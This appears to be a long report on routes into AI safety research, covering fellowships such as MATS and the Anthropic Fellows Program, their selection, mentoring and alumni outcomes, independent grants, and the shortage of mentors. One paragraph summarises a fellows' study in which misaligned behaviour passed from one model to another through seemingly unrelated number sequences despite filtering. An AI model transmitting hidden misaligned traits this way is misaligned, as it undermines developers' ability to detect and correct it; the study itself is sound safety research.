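More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and that it cares much more about their ability to carry out research than about credentials. Its successful fellows include people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an acceptance rate or the number of fellows who lacked all three qualifications.

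MATS also welcomes all backgrounds and does not require experience in AI safety. Yet half of its score for empirical applicants depended on research skills, with a large discount for distant experience, and people with a reference from a safety organisation were nearly three times as likely to get a ranking. Applicants without a paper or a well-placed referee can get in, but they are at a serious disadvantage. The same could be true at Anthropic, which has not published the figures needed to check.

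The two programmes share some assessment. One large MATS stream, in which mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere consider applicants together, used a take-home test that Anthropic designed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds almost no relationship between 87 people's results on the test and their MATS application scores. These people had already passed a demanding selection, so the comparison probably understates how well the score would predict results among all applicants.

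Different fellowships can disagree about the same applicant. yeedrag spent about 52 hours applying to six programmes for 2026, 22 of those hours on MATS. One MATS mentor sent yeedrag a work test without having received an application, and yeedrag got full marks on the coding test, but no offer followed.

Two other programmes offered yeedrag a place. Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, set a five-hour assessment in which applicants received a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a presentation. ERA, another in-person fellowship, asked for recorded answers to set questions and then held an hour-long interview, which yeedrag thought required a solid understanding of AI safety. The whole ERA application took three and a half hours. yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted about 8% of applicants that winter and believed ERA accepted around 1%, so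 MATS, which rejected yeedrag, may well have been less selective than ERA.

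## What happens in a mentored fellowship and where fellows go next

Besides a mentor, a fellowship provides a stipend and money for running experiments. MATS has announced its terms for the cohort starting in January 2027, and Anthropic advertised its own for fellows starting in mid-2026:

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week |
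| Computing budget | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | About $15,000 a month |
| Visas | Help with a US visa | None; fellows need the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month | Possible |

Anthropic pays fellows about 2.6 times as much per week as MATS, though MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London makes up part of the difference. Both programmes have become more generous. Anthropic now pays more than the $2,100 a week it offered its first fellows. MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026 $12,000 for computing over the 12 weeks, and each technical fellow this winter will be able to spend more than that in a month.

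### Who chooses the question

When MATS admits applicants, it tells them who their mentor will probably be. Anthropic admits people to its fellowship first, then matches them with mentors and projects.

At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it in close collaboration with the mentor. Every project has to be empirical and fit the company's research priorities. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, describes fellows as pursuing "original projects", which slightly overstates their role in coming up with the questions.

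The large MATS stream whose mentors consider applicants together works in much the same way. Anthropic opens it with a session where dozens of researchers from several organisations pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of them out before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes the main mentor and decides on its milestones. Fellows can pitch ideas too, but presumably still need a mentor willing to take the idea on.

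Other MATS mentors vary in how much of the project they let fellows choose. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor in AI control proposes several projects by default but also considers fellows' own ideas. At the Alignment Research Center, mentor and fellow look for a project that suits both the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. Abram Demski explains the current state of his research, asks which topics interest each fellow, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. Fellows can at most suggest their own research question, and none of these mentors requires them to.

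In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' research, and some went further by assigning a topic or offering a list to choose from. A newcomer who spends half of a 12-week programme on a question that turns out badly has little time to recover. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. Fellows therefore get a lot of practice at answering research questions, some at choosing between questions other people propose, and much less at finding their own.

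### From the first meeting to the extension

MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is fairly common. Demski adds a two-hour group meeting, while Conmy's weekly hour is a group meeting. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week. The engineer in the earlier example would also get about an hour a week from her SPAR mentor, but would work only ten hours between meetings. A MATS fellow works 40 hours, which is long enough to go some way in the wrong direction before the mentor notices.

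Research managers can catch some of these problems earlier. These MATS employees meet most fellows and mentors every week and help with planning and obstacles, but leave the direction of the research to the mentor. MATS first tried the role in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. Every week a MATS employee asked each of Perez's fellows how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez thought these notes added almost all of the value of his individual check-ins. In the next cohort, the median fellow and the median mentor each estimated that they had got 10% more done because of research management, though nobody checked these estimates against other evidence.

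About halfway through the program, MATS fellows have traditionally submitted a research plan. In winter 2023–24, the plan had to describe the risk that motivated the research, explain how the work would reduce it, and set out a project to do so. Former fellows graded the plans, and many fellows reused parts of theirs in grant applications. Fellows have to write out the argument for their agenda, but only after several weeks of work on it, when it would be awkward to conclude that the project wasn't worth doing.

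The 12 weeks end with a symposium, where fellows present posters to people who work in AI safety. Anthropic's fellows aim for a public output such as a paper. In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a language model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to favour owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. This happened only when both models had the same base model.

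MATS fellows can then apply for an extension. MATS reported in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue and extensions make up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Most fellows therefore stay for nine months or more. MATS bases its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work submitted during the 12 weeks, and accepts about 80% of applicants.

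Fellows have much more autonomy during the extension, so it's probably their best opportunity to pursue their own research question. However, they need their mentor's support to get an extension, which could make them reluctant to question the mentor's agenda in the first 12 weeks.

### Required and optional teaching

MATS has also tried to teach fellows about the field beyond their own projects. yams, Jones and colleagues, writing for MATS, report that seminars were required for the third cohort but optional for the fourth and fifth. On average, fellows in the third cohort said they got less value from them. Fellows who had to read an introductory curriculum and attend discussion groups also valued this less than other fellows valued a similar list of optional readings. yams and colleagues conclude that required teaching takes time away from research and that fellows know best what they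 need.

The ratings don't show that people learn less from required teaching. When seminars are optional, people who expect to get nothing from them stay away and don't rate them. Suppose half of a cohort would rate a seminar 8 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 4. The average is 6 if everyone attends, but 8 if only the first half does. The seminars themselves also differed, since MATS offered far fewer to the fifth cohort than to the fourth and gave priority to its best speakers.

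When the teaching was optional, attendance fell during the program as fellows concentrated on their projects. In winter 2023–24, MATS tried a compromise, enrolling fellows by default in seven weekly discussions but letting them opt out. Topics included how hard alignment is and which safety research should come first. The median fellow attended four discussions, and 57% would have preferred fewer.

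For the wider field, the lesson from MATS is probably that required teaching fits better before a fellowship than during it. MATS fellows had a few weeks to produce results, so studying someone else's agenda took time from their own. People on a BlueDot or ARENA course have signed up to be taught, and MATS's experience gives little reason to think they would object to required reading. If teaching is optional, fellows are most likely to miss material their project doesn't immediately need, such as the case against the agenda it belongs to. Courses could teach this material before a fellowship begins, or fellowships could build it into something fellows already have to do, such as the research plan.

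yams and colleagues also doubt that a standard curriculum does much for Connectors, MATS's name for people who originate research directions. The senior people they interviewed thought Connectors develop through regular debate with others in the field, which takes a long time and produces little along the way. They therefore recommend that MATS give Connectors time to develop without judging them on short-term results. But they also recommend that MATS take more Iterators, who run experiments quickly within existing directions, because Iterators are easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

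### What programmes report about their alumni

In its summer 2026 announcement, MATS claimed that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In its announcement for winter 2027, it put the share at 75% but counted only people who finished before 2026. The share may have fallen, or the difference may come from the change in which alumni were counted. MATS didn't define working in AI safety or explain how it traced alumni in either announcement.

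MATS has also surveyed its alumni, and 46% responded in 2024. At that response rate, even if 80% of respondents worked in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if no non-respondents did, to 91%, if all of them did.

The 2025 survey probably reached a smaller share of alumni. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection process, reports 123 responses from alumni who chose to take part. MATS counted 446 fellows around the end of that year, so a little over a quarter responded.

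The analysis groups 106 respondents by cohort. Overall, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation, far more than the 75 to 80% MATS claims for all alumni. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. Some of the coding also looks doubtful, because 94% of the most recent cohort were recorded as working at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, a company building the most advanced AI models. About 64% of all respondents had published something since MATS, but the share was much lower in the latest cohort, whose members had had less time to publish.

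The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Skills come first in the table, but according to the accompanying text, connections and résumés dominate the list and alumni named skills less often. The text would be more accurate if it meant résumés, connections and references combined, which had 75 mentions to 32 for skills, though some of those mentions could come from the same people. Skills lead résumés by only two respondents, so the order of the top two means little.

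Anthropic currently reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. In its earlier advertisement for mid-2026, it reported that over 80% had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Rumage attributes the 80% to the first cohort, which was a small pilot.

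The two sets of figures measure different things, so the difference between them may not mean that results got worse as the programme grew. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and recent fellows may not have finished theirs. Fellows can also turn down job offers, so the rate of offers could have stayed the same while a smaller share joined.

If the 35% holds for 200 fellows, about 70 people have joined Anthropic this way. That is a lot for a company where Glass.ai, using a broad definition, counted 119 people in safety-related work this spring. Anthropic looks for fellows who are interested in a full-time job there, so the fellowship also serves as a long job trial. Its hiring rate is a weaker guide to the prospects of someone who wants to work elsewhere.

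### Moving from one fellowship to another

Some people finish a fellowship and start another. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in one of nine fellowships, some of which were in policy or journalism, and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of the 647, 80 had done another before the fellowship being studied, and 72 did one afterwards.

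Of the 218 people from MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one afterwards. At ERA, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one afterwards. People seem to use ERA as a step towards other programmes more often than they use MATS, although MATS fellows also have less need for a second programme because of its long extension.

These figures probably miss some moves. Clay's data includes people who were still in a fellowship and had not had a chance to start another. It also covers only what people posted on LinkedIn, where he thinks they are less likely to mention less competitive programmes.

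Clay doubts that it is efficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship, since he chose programmes that he thought could lead straight into a job. A commenter on his analysis was less worried, because some people may need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, and others three. LinkedIn profiles can't settle this because they don't show whether someone took a second fellowship to learn a different kind of research or because they couldn't find a job. In both cases, another mentored place goes to someone who has already had one.

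Clay also estimated that 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety, though he warns that this figure is approximate. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier AI companies but not on teams explicitly working on safety.

### What fellows would have done otherwise

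A fellowship could have excellent results because it picks people who would have succeeded anyway. MATS strongly favours applicants who have already done relevant research, and many of its fellows had other ways to continue in research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have been doing without the programme, 37% said independent alignment research (24% without a mentor and 13% with one). Another 21% said they would have been working outside alignment at a technology company, and 13% said they would have been taking classes.

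Suppose 75 out of 100 fellows end up working in AI safety, but 50 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship then added 25 people to the field. It may also have helped the other 50 enter the field sooner or do better work, which a count of jobs would not measure.

MATS could test whether the fellowship changes what people do next by awarding some of its places by lottery. Its streams rank more applicants than it can admit, so it could identify, say, 60 applicants near the cut-off whom the streams liked about equally, and offer places to 30 of them at random. It would trace all 60 two years later. Reviewers who didn't know who had been offered a place would then judge their jobs and publications, using a definition of safety work fixed in advance. The lottery would probably lower the quality of the cohort very little, since MATS's selection process is poor at choosing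 between strong applicants.

If 75% of the lottery winners and 55% of the losers were working in the field after two years, a study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One year's intake of three cohorts would be enough. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 330 people in each group, or nearly four years' intake.

Many of the losers would go to other fellowships, as yeedrag did after MATS made no offer. The study would therefore measure what MATS adds beyond the next best option, which is useful to an applicant choosing between programmes. A donor deciding whether to fund fellowships at all would need to know what happened to the losers who found no place anywhere. They would not be a random group, so comparing them with the winners would bring back the original problem.

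MATS could learn something sooner by tracking the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and comparing them with the fellows whom streams had ranked just above them. The streams preferred the fellows, so selection would account for some of any difference between the groups, but far less than in a survey that leaves out everyone MATS turned away.

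## Entering without a fellowship: direct hiring and independent grants

People who can't get or don't want a fellowship can apply for jobs that use their existing skills, or raise money to do independent research. Engineers have a better chance of being hired directly. Independent research suits people who already know what they want to work on.

### Getting hired directly

80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer can apply for research contributor jobs straight away. A background in machine learning helps but isn't essential, and some of the engineering jobs require little knowledge of AI safety. Employers look for evidence that a person can do hard technical work. As a rough test, Google DeepMind's safety team once told applicants it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager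 at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

Theoretical research jobs are scarcer and call for different skills. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

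These standards are at least three years old. Many people now write code with the help of language models, so reproducing a paper is probably weaker evidence of programming skill than it used to be. It can still show that the person noticed when a result didn't hold up and worked out why. 80,000 Hours suggests publishing the code or blogging about the work, and getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it.

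Applicants for engineering jobs often have a coding interview, in which they solve short programming problems. Some employers also set a work trial, in which applicants do a sample of the job. Huon Porteous, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, wanted prospective advisers to do a work trial before he made an offer.

People can also enter by taking a different job at an AI company and moving to its safety team later. An employee can get to know the team and show it finished work, which is much harder for an outsider. 80,000 Hours notes that contributors can become research leads without a PhD, and that the boundary between the two roles is blurring at some large companies. Nobody seems to have counted how many people seek a transfer to a safety team and never get one. People waiting to transfer may be helping to build more powerful models, which 80,000 Hours warns could do harm.

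Hoskin, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought the mentorship bottleneck was "way lower" for people who came through academia or software engineering, the routes her team recommended most. She was replying in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, probably in 2023, to someone who had applied to at least five fellowships with six to 31 applicants per place, and she agreed that the shortage of mentors was frustrating. Porteous, another adviser, added that working as an engineer first would improve people's chances and give them a good alternative if they never got a safety job.

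This is plausible for engineering skills, because ordinary companies can teach them without taking up a safety researcher's time. But Hoskin gave no figures, and these engineers still have to compete for safety jobs later. The advisers acknowledged that jobs at research labs had become very competitive, and according to 80,000 Hours' own guide, it is hard to get hired because there are too few managers. I suspect that people who start in ordinary careers mostly reach the same bottleneck later, though they earn a salary in the meantime.

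Alexandra Souly combined the software and academic routes. She was an engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a programme called *Career development and transition funding*, which paid for her master's degree in machine learning and a summer of preparation. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she co-authored a widely used test of whether people can trick models into giving harmful answers. She went on to join Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving chose her story to advertise the programme, so her success may not be typical.

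### How independent research on grants worked in 2021

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (John Wentworth, 2021) is a cheerful account of working alone. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and set his own research agenda. Applying for a grant took him about a day, and he usually had a decision in about a month. He recommended the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had given him several grants.

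The application was quick because most of the work came before it. Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, and got his first grant a year later. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start that they wanted to do independent research would need only a few months. They would have to read widely, choose a strategy, explain it in posts on LessWrong and perhaps revise it after criticism, probably while living on savings.

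Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, told Wentworth that a successful applicant usually did one of three things:

- wrote an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a serious research strategy, which was rare
- had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
- had already published something online that showed the same understanding.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on their online writing. He advised them to explain how they arrived at their ideas, with plenty of examples, because readers would not share their assumptions.

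A researcher on an independent grant worked for some months without a supervisor and then applied again. LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. That average would have paid Wentworth for less than six months, although it includes grants to organisations. Because a decision took a month, someone on a six-month grant had to reapply by the end of the fifth month, perhaps before the research had produced much.

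Some applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) waited far longer than a month for a response. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days. In 2023, LTFF was unsure of its income and temporarily held back funding for about the weakest 40% of the proposals that met its standard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

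### Who funds individuals in 2026

LTFF closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, and that other funders now support much of the same work. He also found that some grants, including those to individuals, caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund, so he had begun to limit what he would consider.

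EA Funds has replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time but started with only about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000. Its main concern is a shortage of organisations, because it thinks the field already has plenty of programmes for developing people. Someone who wants to found a research group may therefore have a better chance of a grant than someone who wants to work alone.

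Up to three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Evaluators there rank projects, and donors decide whose rankings to follow. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million. Individuals can apply, but they compete with established organisations.

In addition to teaching, BlueDot Impact has become a major funder of individuals. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* lists much larger awards, totaling $5.3 million for 84 people working on AI safety or biosecurity. The average is about $63,000, or eight months of Wentworth's 2021 income.

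The main options for an individual are now:

| Programme | Amount | Time to decision | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Not stated | A project or a period of exploration, including living costs |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | Full-time work or skill-building for an agreed period; rarely a degree |
| Coefficient Giving | No stated range | Usually within six weeks | Independent study, degrees, unpaid internships, career exploration |
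| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No target yet | Early-stage projects and some training |
| Lightcone Commons | No stated range | Rounds planned every three months | Projects, including small and early ones |

Coefficient Giving is the clearest source of money for study. It says it might fund, for example, a software engineer studying alone for three months, a physics PhD spending six months on machine learning and interpretability projects, or a professor taking a year's sabbatical. BlueDot will fund someone to fill a gap in their skills, but expects them to produce something valuable even if the original plan fails.

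Some routes are closed to certain applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't support independent researchers unless they have a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages the money for them. BlueDot can't send money to China, India, Russia or about 20 other countries, while Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from anywhere. In May 2026, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving began a several-week period of jointly assessing applications to Coefficient Giving's programme, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions.

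Funding for AI safety may soon be much more plentiful. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can assess where the money should go. Parikh doubts that assessment time is the main constraint, and would rather the field got better at noticing underrated ideas. If either is right, a newcomer with an unusual plan may have more trouble finding someone able to judge it than someone willing to fund it.

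### How much of an agenda an applicant needs

Wentworth advised people seeking a grant to start by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. Both questions are slightly adapted from ones the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs. In Wentworth's experience, newcomers most often went wrong by having no idea what was holding alignment research back or how their own work would help. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer both questions clearly got funded.

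His reason was that the field had no agreed way of even framing its problems. A newcomer who joined an existing project could rely on someone else's judgement that it was worth doing, but an independent researcher had to make that judgement alone. He also warned that arguments invented after choosing a project would not make it a better choice. He recommended drawing on knowledge that few people in the field had, to avoid repeating what others had tried. His own work borrowed from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

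Steve Byrnes, another independent researcher, replied that he had started with no such ambition. In March 2019, he took up alignment as a hobby alongside a full-time job and children, hoping eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk and had some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He then blogged about different ideas for roughly a year before applying to LTFF, which rejected him but advised him on what was missing. Someone forwarded his application, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

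Byrnes accepted that people should understand the field's main obstacles before they ask for money to research full-time, but he argued that nobody can be expected to understand them while still learning. Wentworth then quoted him in the guide and stressed that answering Hamming's questions was only one way to get funded. So they disagreed less about what a grant-funded researcher needs than about how ambitious a beginner should be. Both men succeeded, and we can't tell from their stories how many others wrote for a year and never got a grant.

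Applicants for current career-change grants don't need a full research agenda. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and any university transcripts. It accepts that plans may not work out, but wants evidence that applicants have thought in reasonable detail about how their career could reduce a catastrophic risk. BlueDot asks for recent work, milestones, a budget and a "theory of change" that explains how the work could eventually reduce risk. Applicants don't need to know exactly how they will contribute, but they do need a serious hypothesis and a way to test it.

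The engineer in the earlier example could propose four months of work on probes that detect misbehaviour. She would spend six weeks reproducing a published result, then try the probe on a different model. If it failed, she would write up why and switch to evaluations. She could draft this plan after a 30-hour course, but her theory of change would probably repeat what the course taught her about interpretability, so the plan wouldn't show that she could choose an important research problem herself. BlueDot might reasonably fund her anyway, because she would be testing whether she is suited to the work.

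### Working alone

Independent researchers get little help unless they seek it out. 80,000 Hours finds that many people struggle to learn alone because they have less structure and mentorship. Wentworth observed that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining a disagreement takes so much work. They are much more likely to respond to a direct request for feedback. A researcher who doesn't ask may be unable to tell whether silence means an idea is bad, badly explained or unread.

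BlueDot provides some structure by requiring weekly written updates and regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. This could catch a stalled project early, but BlueDot's contact represents a funder and may know little about the research. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers selected projects money, along with a desk in San Francisco or Berlin and access to its advisers and computers, which could reduce isolation.

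Grant income is also less secure than a salary. Recipients of BlueDot's grants are not employees, must handle their own tax, and have to return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. Experiments may cost more than the researcher's living expenses. A researcher who spent the $16,000 a month that MATS allows for computing would use up an average Career Transition Grant in under four months, with nothing left for rent. Working alone is therefore much more practical for theory or for experiments on small models.

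Independent researchers can abandon a direction without losing a mentor's endorsement. Bryce Cai received a grant from Coefficient Giving and planned to work through introductory projects in interpretability and control. When a biosecurity organisation offered him an internship, he dropped the plan with the funder's support, and the internship led to a permanent job. Some grants are less flexible. BlueDot, for example, requires recipients of its *Rapid Grants* to get written approval before making a material change.

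This freedom is most useful to someone who already has an idea that no mentor wants to supervise. A beginner without such an idea would probably do better to use a short grant for study and keep applying for mentored places, because someone working alone can go months before anyone points out a basic mistake.

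## Why there are too few mentors

A newcomer looking for a mentored place needs an experienced researcher who can spare an hour or two a week, and few can. MATS has twice interviewed people who run, staff and fund AI safety organisations about whom they want to hire. In the second round, interviewees said a major reason organisations with money hire so few beginners is that too few people are able to supervise them.

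### What employers and funders told MATS

yams and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They promised anonymity and published only what they took to be the consensus, so outsiders can't tell how many people held each view. John Teichman held the second round for MATS in late 2025. He did 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

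MATS chose the organisations, and it depends on donors who want to know that its fellows are needed. However, Teichman's main finding is not very favourable to MATS, since it implies that employers can't take on many of the junior researchers who come out of fellowships.

MATS used the 2024 interviews to describe three types of researcher. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, develop their own theory of the problem and use it to decide which experiments are worth running. Iterators, of whom Ethan Perez is the main example, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Even inexperienced Iterators can help a team that has many experiments to run. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects or communicating the work. The types become harder to tell apart as people gain experience.

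In 2024, employers and funders wanted these types in the following order:

| Who was asked | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

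The companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas and had little need for another. As organisations approached 20 staff, they needed people to manage the others. University researchers also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

Funders thought there were plenty of talented independent researchers. They wanted more proposals within a few existing directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. This is very different from Wentworth's 2021 advice to start by asking what the most important problems are, although an applicant who did so could still choose an existing direction.

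yams and colleagues had begun the study to investigate a common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations that wanted more people in charge, and even there, the ability to work with others often mattered more than original insight. Smaller organisations already had ideas from their founders or senior advisers.

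Interviews with existing organisations probably understate the need for people who could start new ones. One reader compared these interviews to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A co-author replied that the team had deliberately said little about founding organisations, because that depends on the strategy of the whole field. Employers may also overlook research agendas that nobody is pursuing, since a job they can't fill is easier to notice.

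In late 2025, organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems did more of the daily work of running experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, describes a similar change in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He also advised on Teichman's study, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

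This forecast is too uncertain for a newcomer to rely on heavily. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and Teichman acknowledges that MATS hasn't formally checked how well the earlier report held up. He adds that AI companies still want Iterators, but increasingly look for ones with excellent research taste. So an employer may value Connectors more and still not hire anyone whose only strength is having ideas.

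### How the shortage sustains itself

Teichman's interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, they said, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. They also said that a bad hire uses up supervision that someone else could have had.

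To avoid bad hires, organisations rely on people they trust. They learn most about a candidate from having worked with them, or from the recommendation of a colleague with an established reputation. Ordinary academic references carry little weight, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that references from top advisers are one reason many MATS alumni have succeeded.

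A newcomer needs a mentored place to earn such a reference, but programmes that offer these places prefer applicants who already have a reference. People who never get in miss much of the supervised practice that could help them become senior researchers, so the field has fewer supervisors a few years later.

AI tools may be making the shortage of mentors worse. The employers found that senior engineers used coding agents much more effectively than juniors. The seniors noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. An organisation can respond by giving routine work to an AI system supervised by a senior engineer. But yams and colleagues wrote that Iterators develop their judgement by running large numbers of experiments. If AI systems take over those experiments, junior researchers will need another way to learn to tell when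 a result is wrong.

The chain doesn't explain every case. Some larger organisations in the 2025 interviews could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented them from hiring. AI companies also used their existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that involve building safety measures into products. More mentors would not create either kind of job for an outsider.

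### Counting mentors at MATS

Since 2023, MATS has grown much more in mentors than in fellows:

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants per place | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 6.8 | 2.7–3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | – | 98 | 57 | – | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 | 18.4 | 1.2 |

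The figures for summer 2023 come from MATS's own retrospective. MATS gives the number of mentors for the following winter as 20 in one place and 23 in another. The summer 2025 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025* page. MATS announced the figures for summer 2026, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, before that summer began.

Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, the number of applicants to MATS increased 4.8 times, places doubled, and the number of mentors increased 6.7 times. Applicants per mentor fell from 31 to 22. If each mentor had still taken four fellows in 2026, as in 2023, MATS would have had 400 places and applicants would have had better odds than in 2023. The number of mentors alone therefore can't explain why it became so much harder to get in.

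However, the two counts may not be comparable. In 2023, MATS listed 15 people and divided the places between them. In 2026, some projects in its largest stream also had co-mentors, who attended meetings when needed. Some co-mentors were as involved as the main mentor, but others presumably did much less. If the average fellow in 2026 had two mentors, each mentor would have worked with 2.4 fellows, twice the simple ratio of fellows to mentors. MATS has also added tracks in policy and other subjects, whose mentors do not help someone who wants to do technical research.

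In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS wrote that fellows had worked with "more than 100 mentors" in total since late 2021, yet it expected 100 that summer alone. "More than 100" may have been a cautious description of a much larger number. If not, either very few of the 2026 mentors were new or MATS had begun to count people it used to leave out.

### Hours, money and jobs

Mentors have limited time. In winter 2023–24, the average fellow at MATS reported three hours of contact a week with their mentor. Across 63 fellows, this comes to about 190 hours a week, or eight to nine per mentor, though it counts a group meeting once for every fellow who attended. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 74% said that mentoring was already taking time from their research outside MATS.

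Even so, MATS couldn't afford to fund all the fellows its mentors wanted in either 2023 cohort. For the winter cohort, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more people, over a quarter of the cohort. In its summer retrospective, MATS described mentor time as its main bottleneck, but more funding would have created places more directly than more mentors.

The supply of volunteer mentors has changed too. In summer 2023, MATS turned down only about two people who had offered to mentor. Two years later, it received 115 applications to mentor, and 57 mentors took part. MATS doesn't explain the gap between those two numbers, which could reflect its standards, its budget or the mentors' own plans. Kidd told Haimes that the committee that selects mentors consists of leading experts whom Coefficient Giving, a large funder of MATS, would also consult. The shortage at MATS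 seems to be more of mentors whom these experts trust than of people willing to mentor.

High standards can also leave an available mentor without fellows. In summer 2023, one mentor took no fellows because none of the applicants was good enough. It's hard to say whether this was a shortage of mentors or of good applicants, since a mentor willing to spend longer teaching the basics might have accepted someone.

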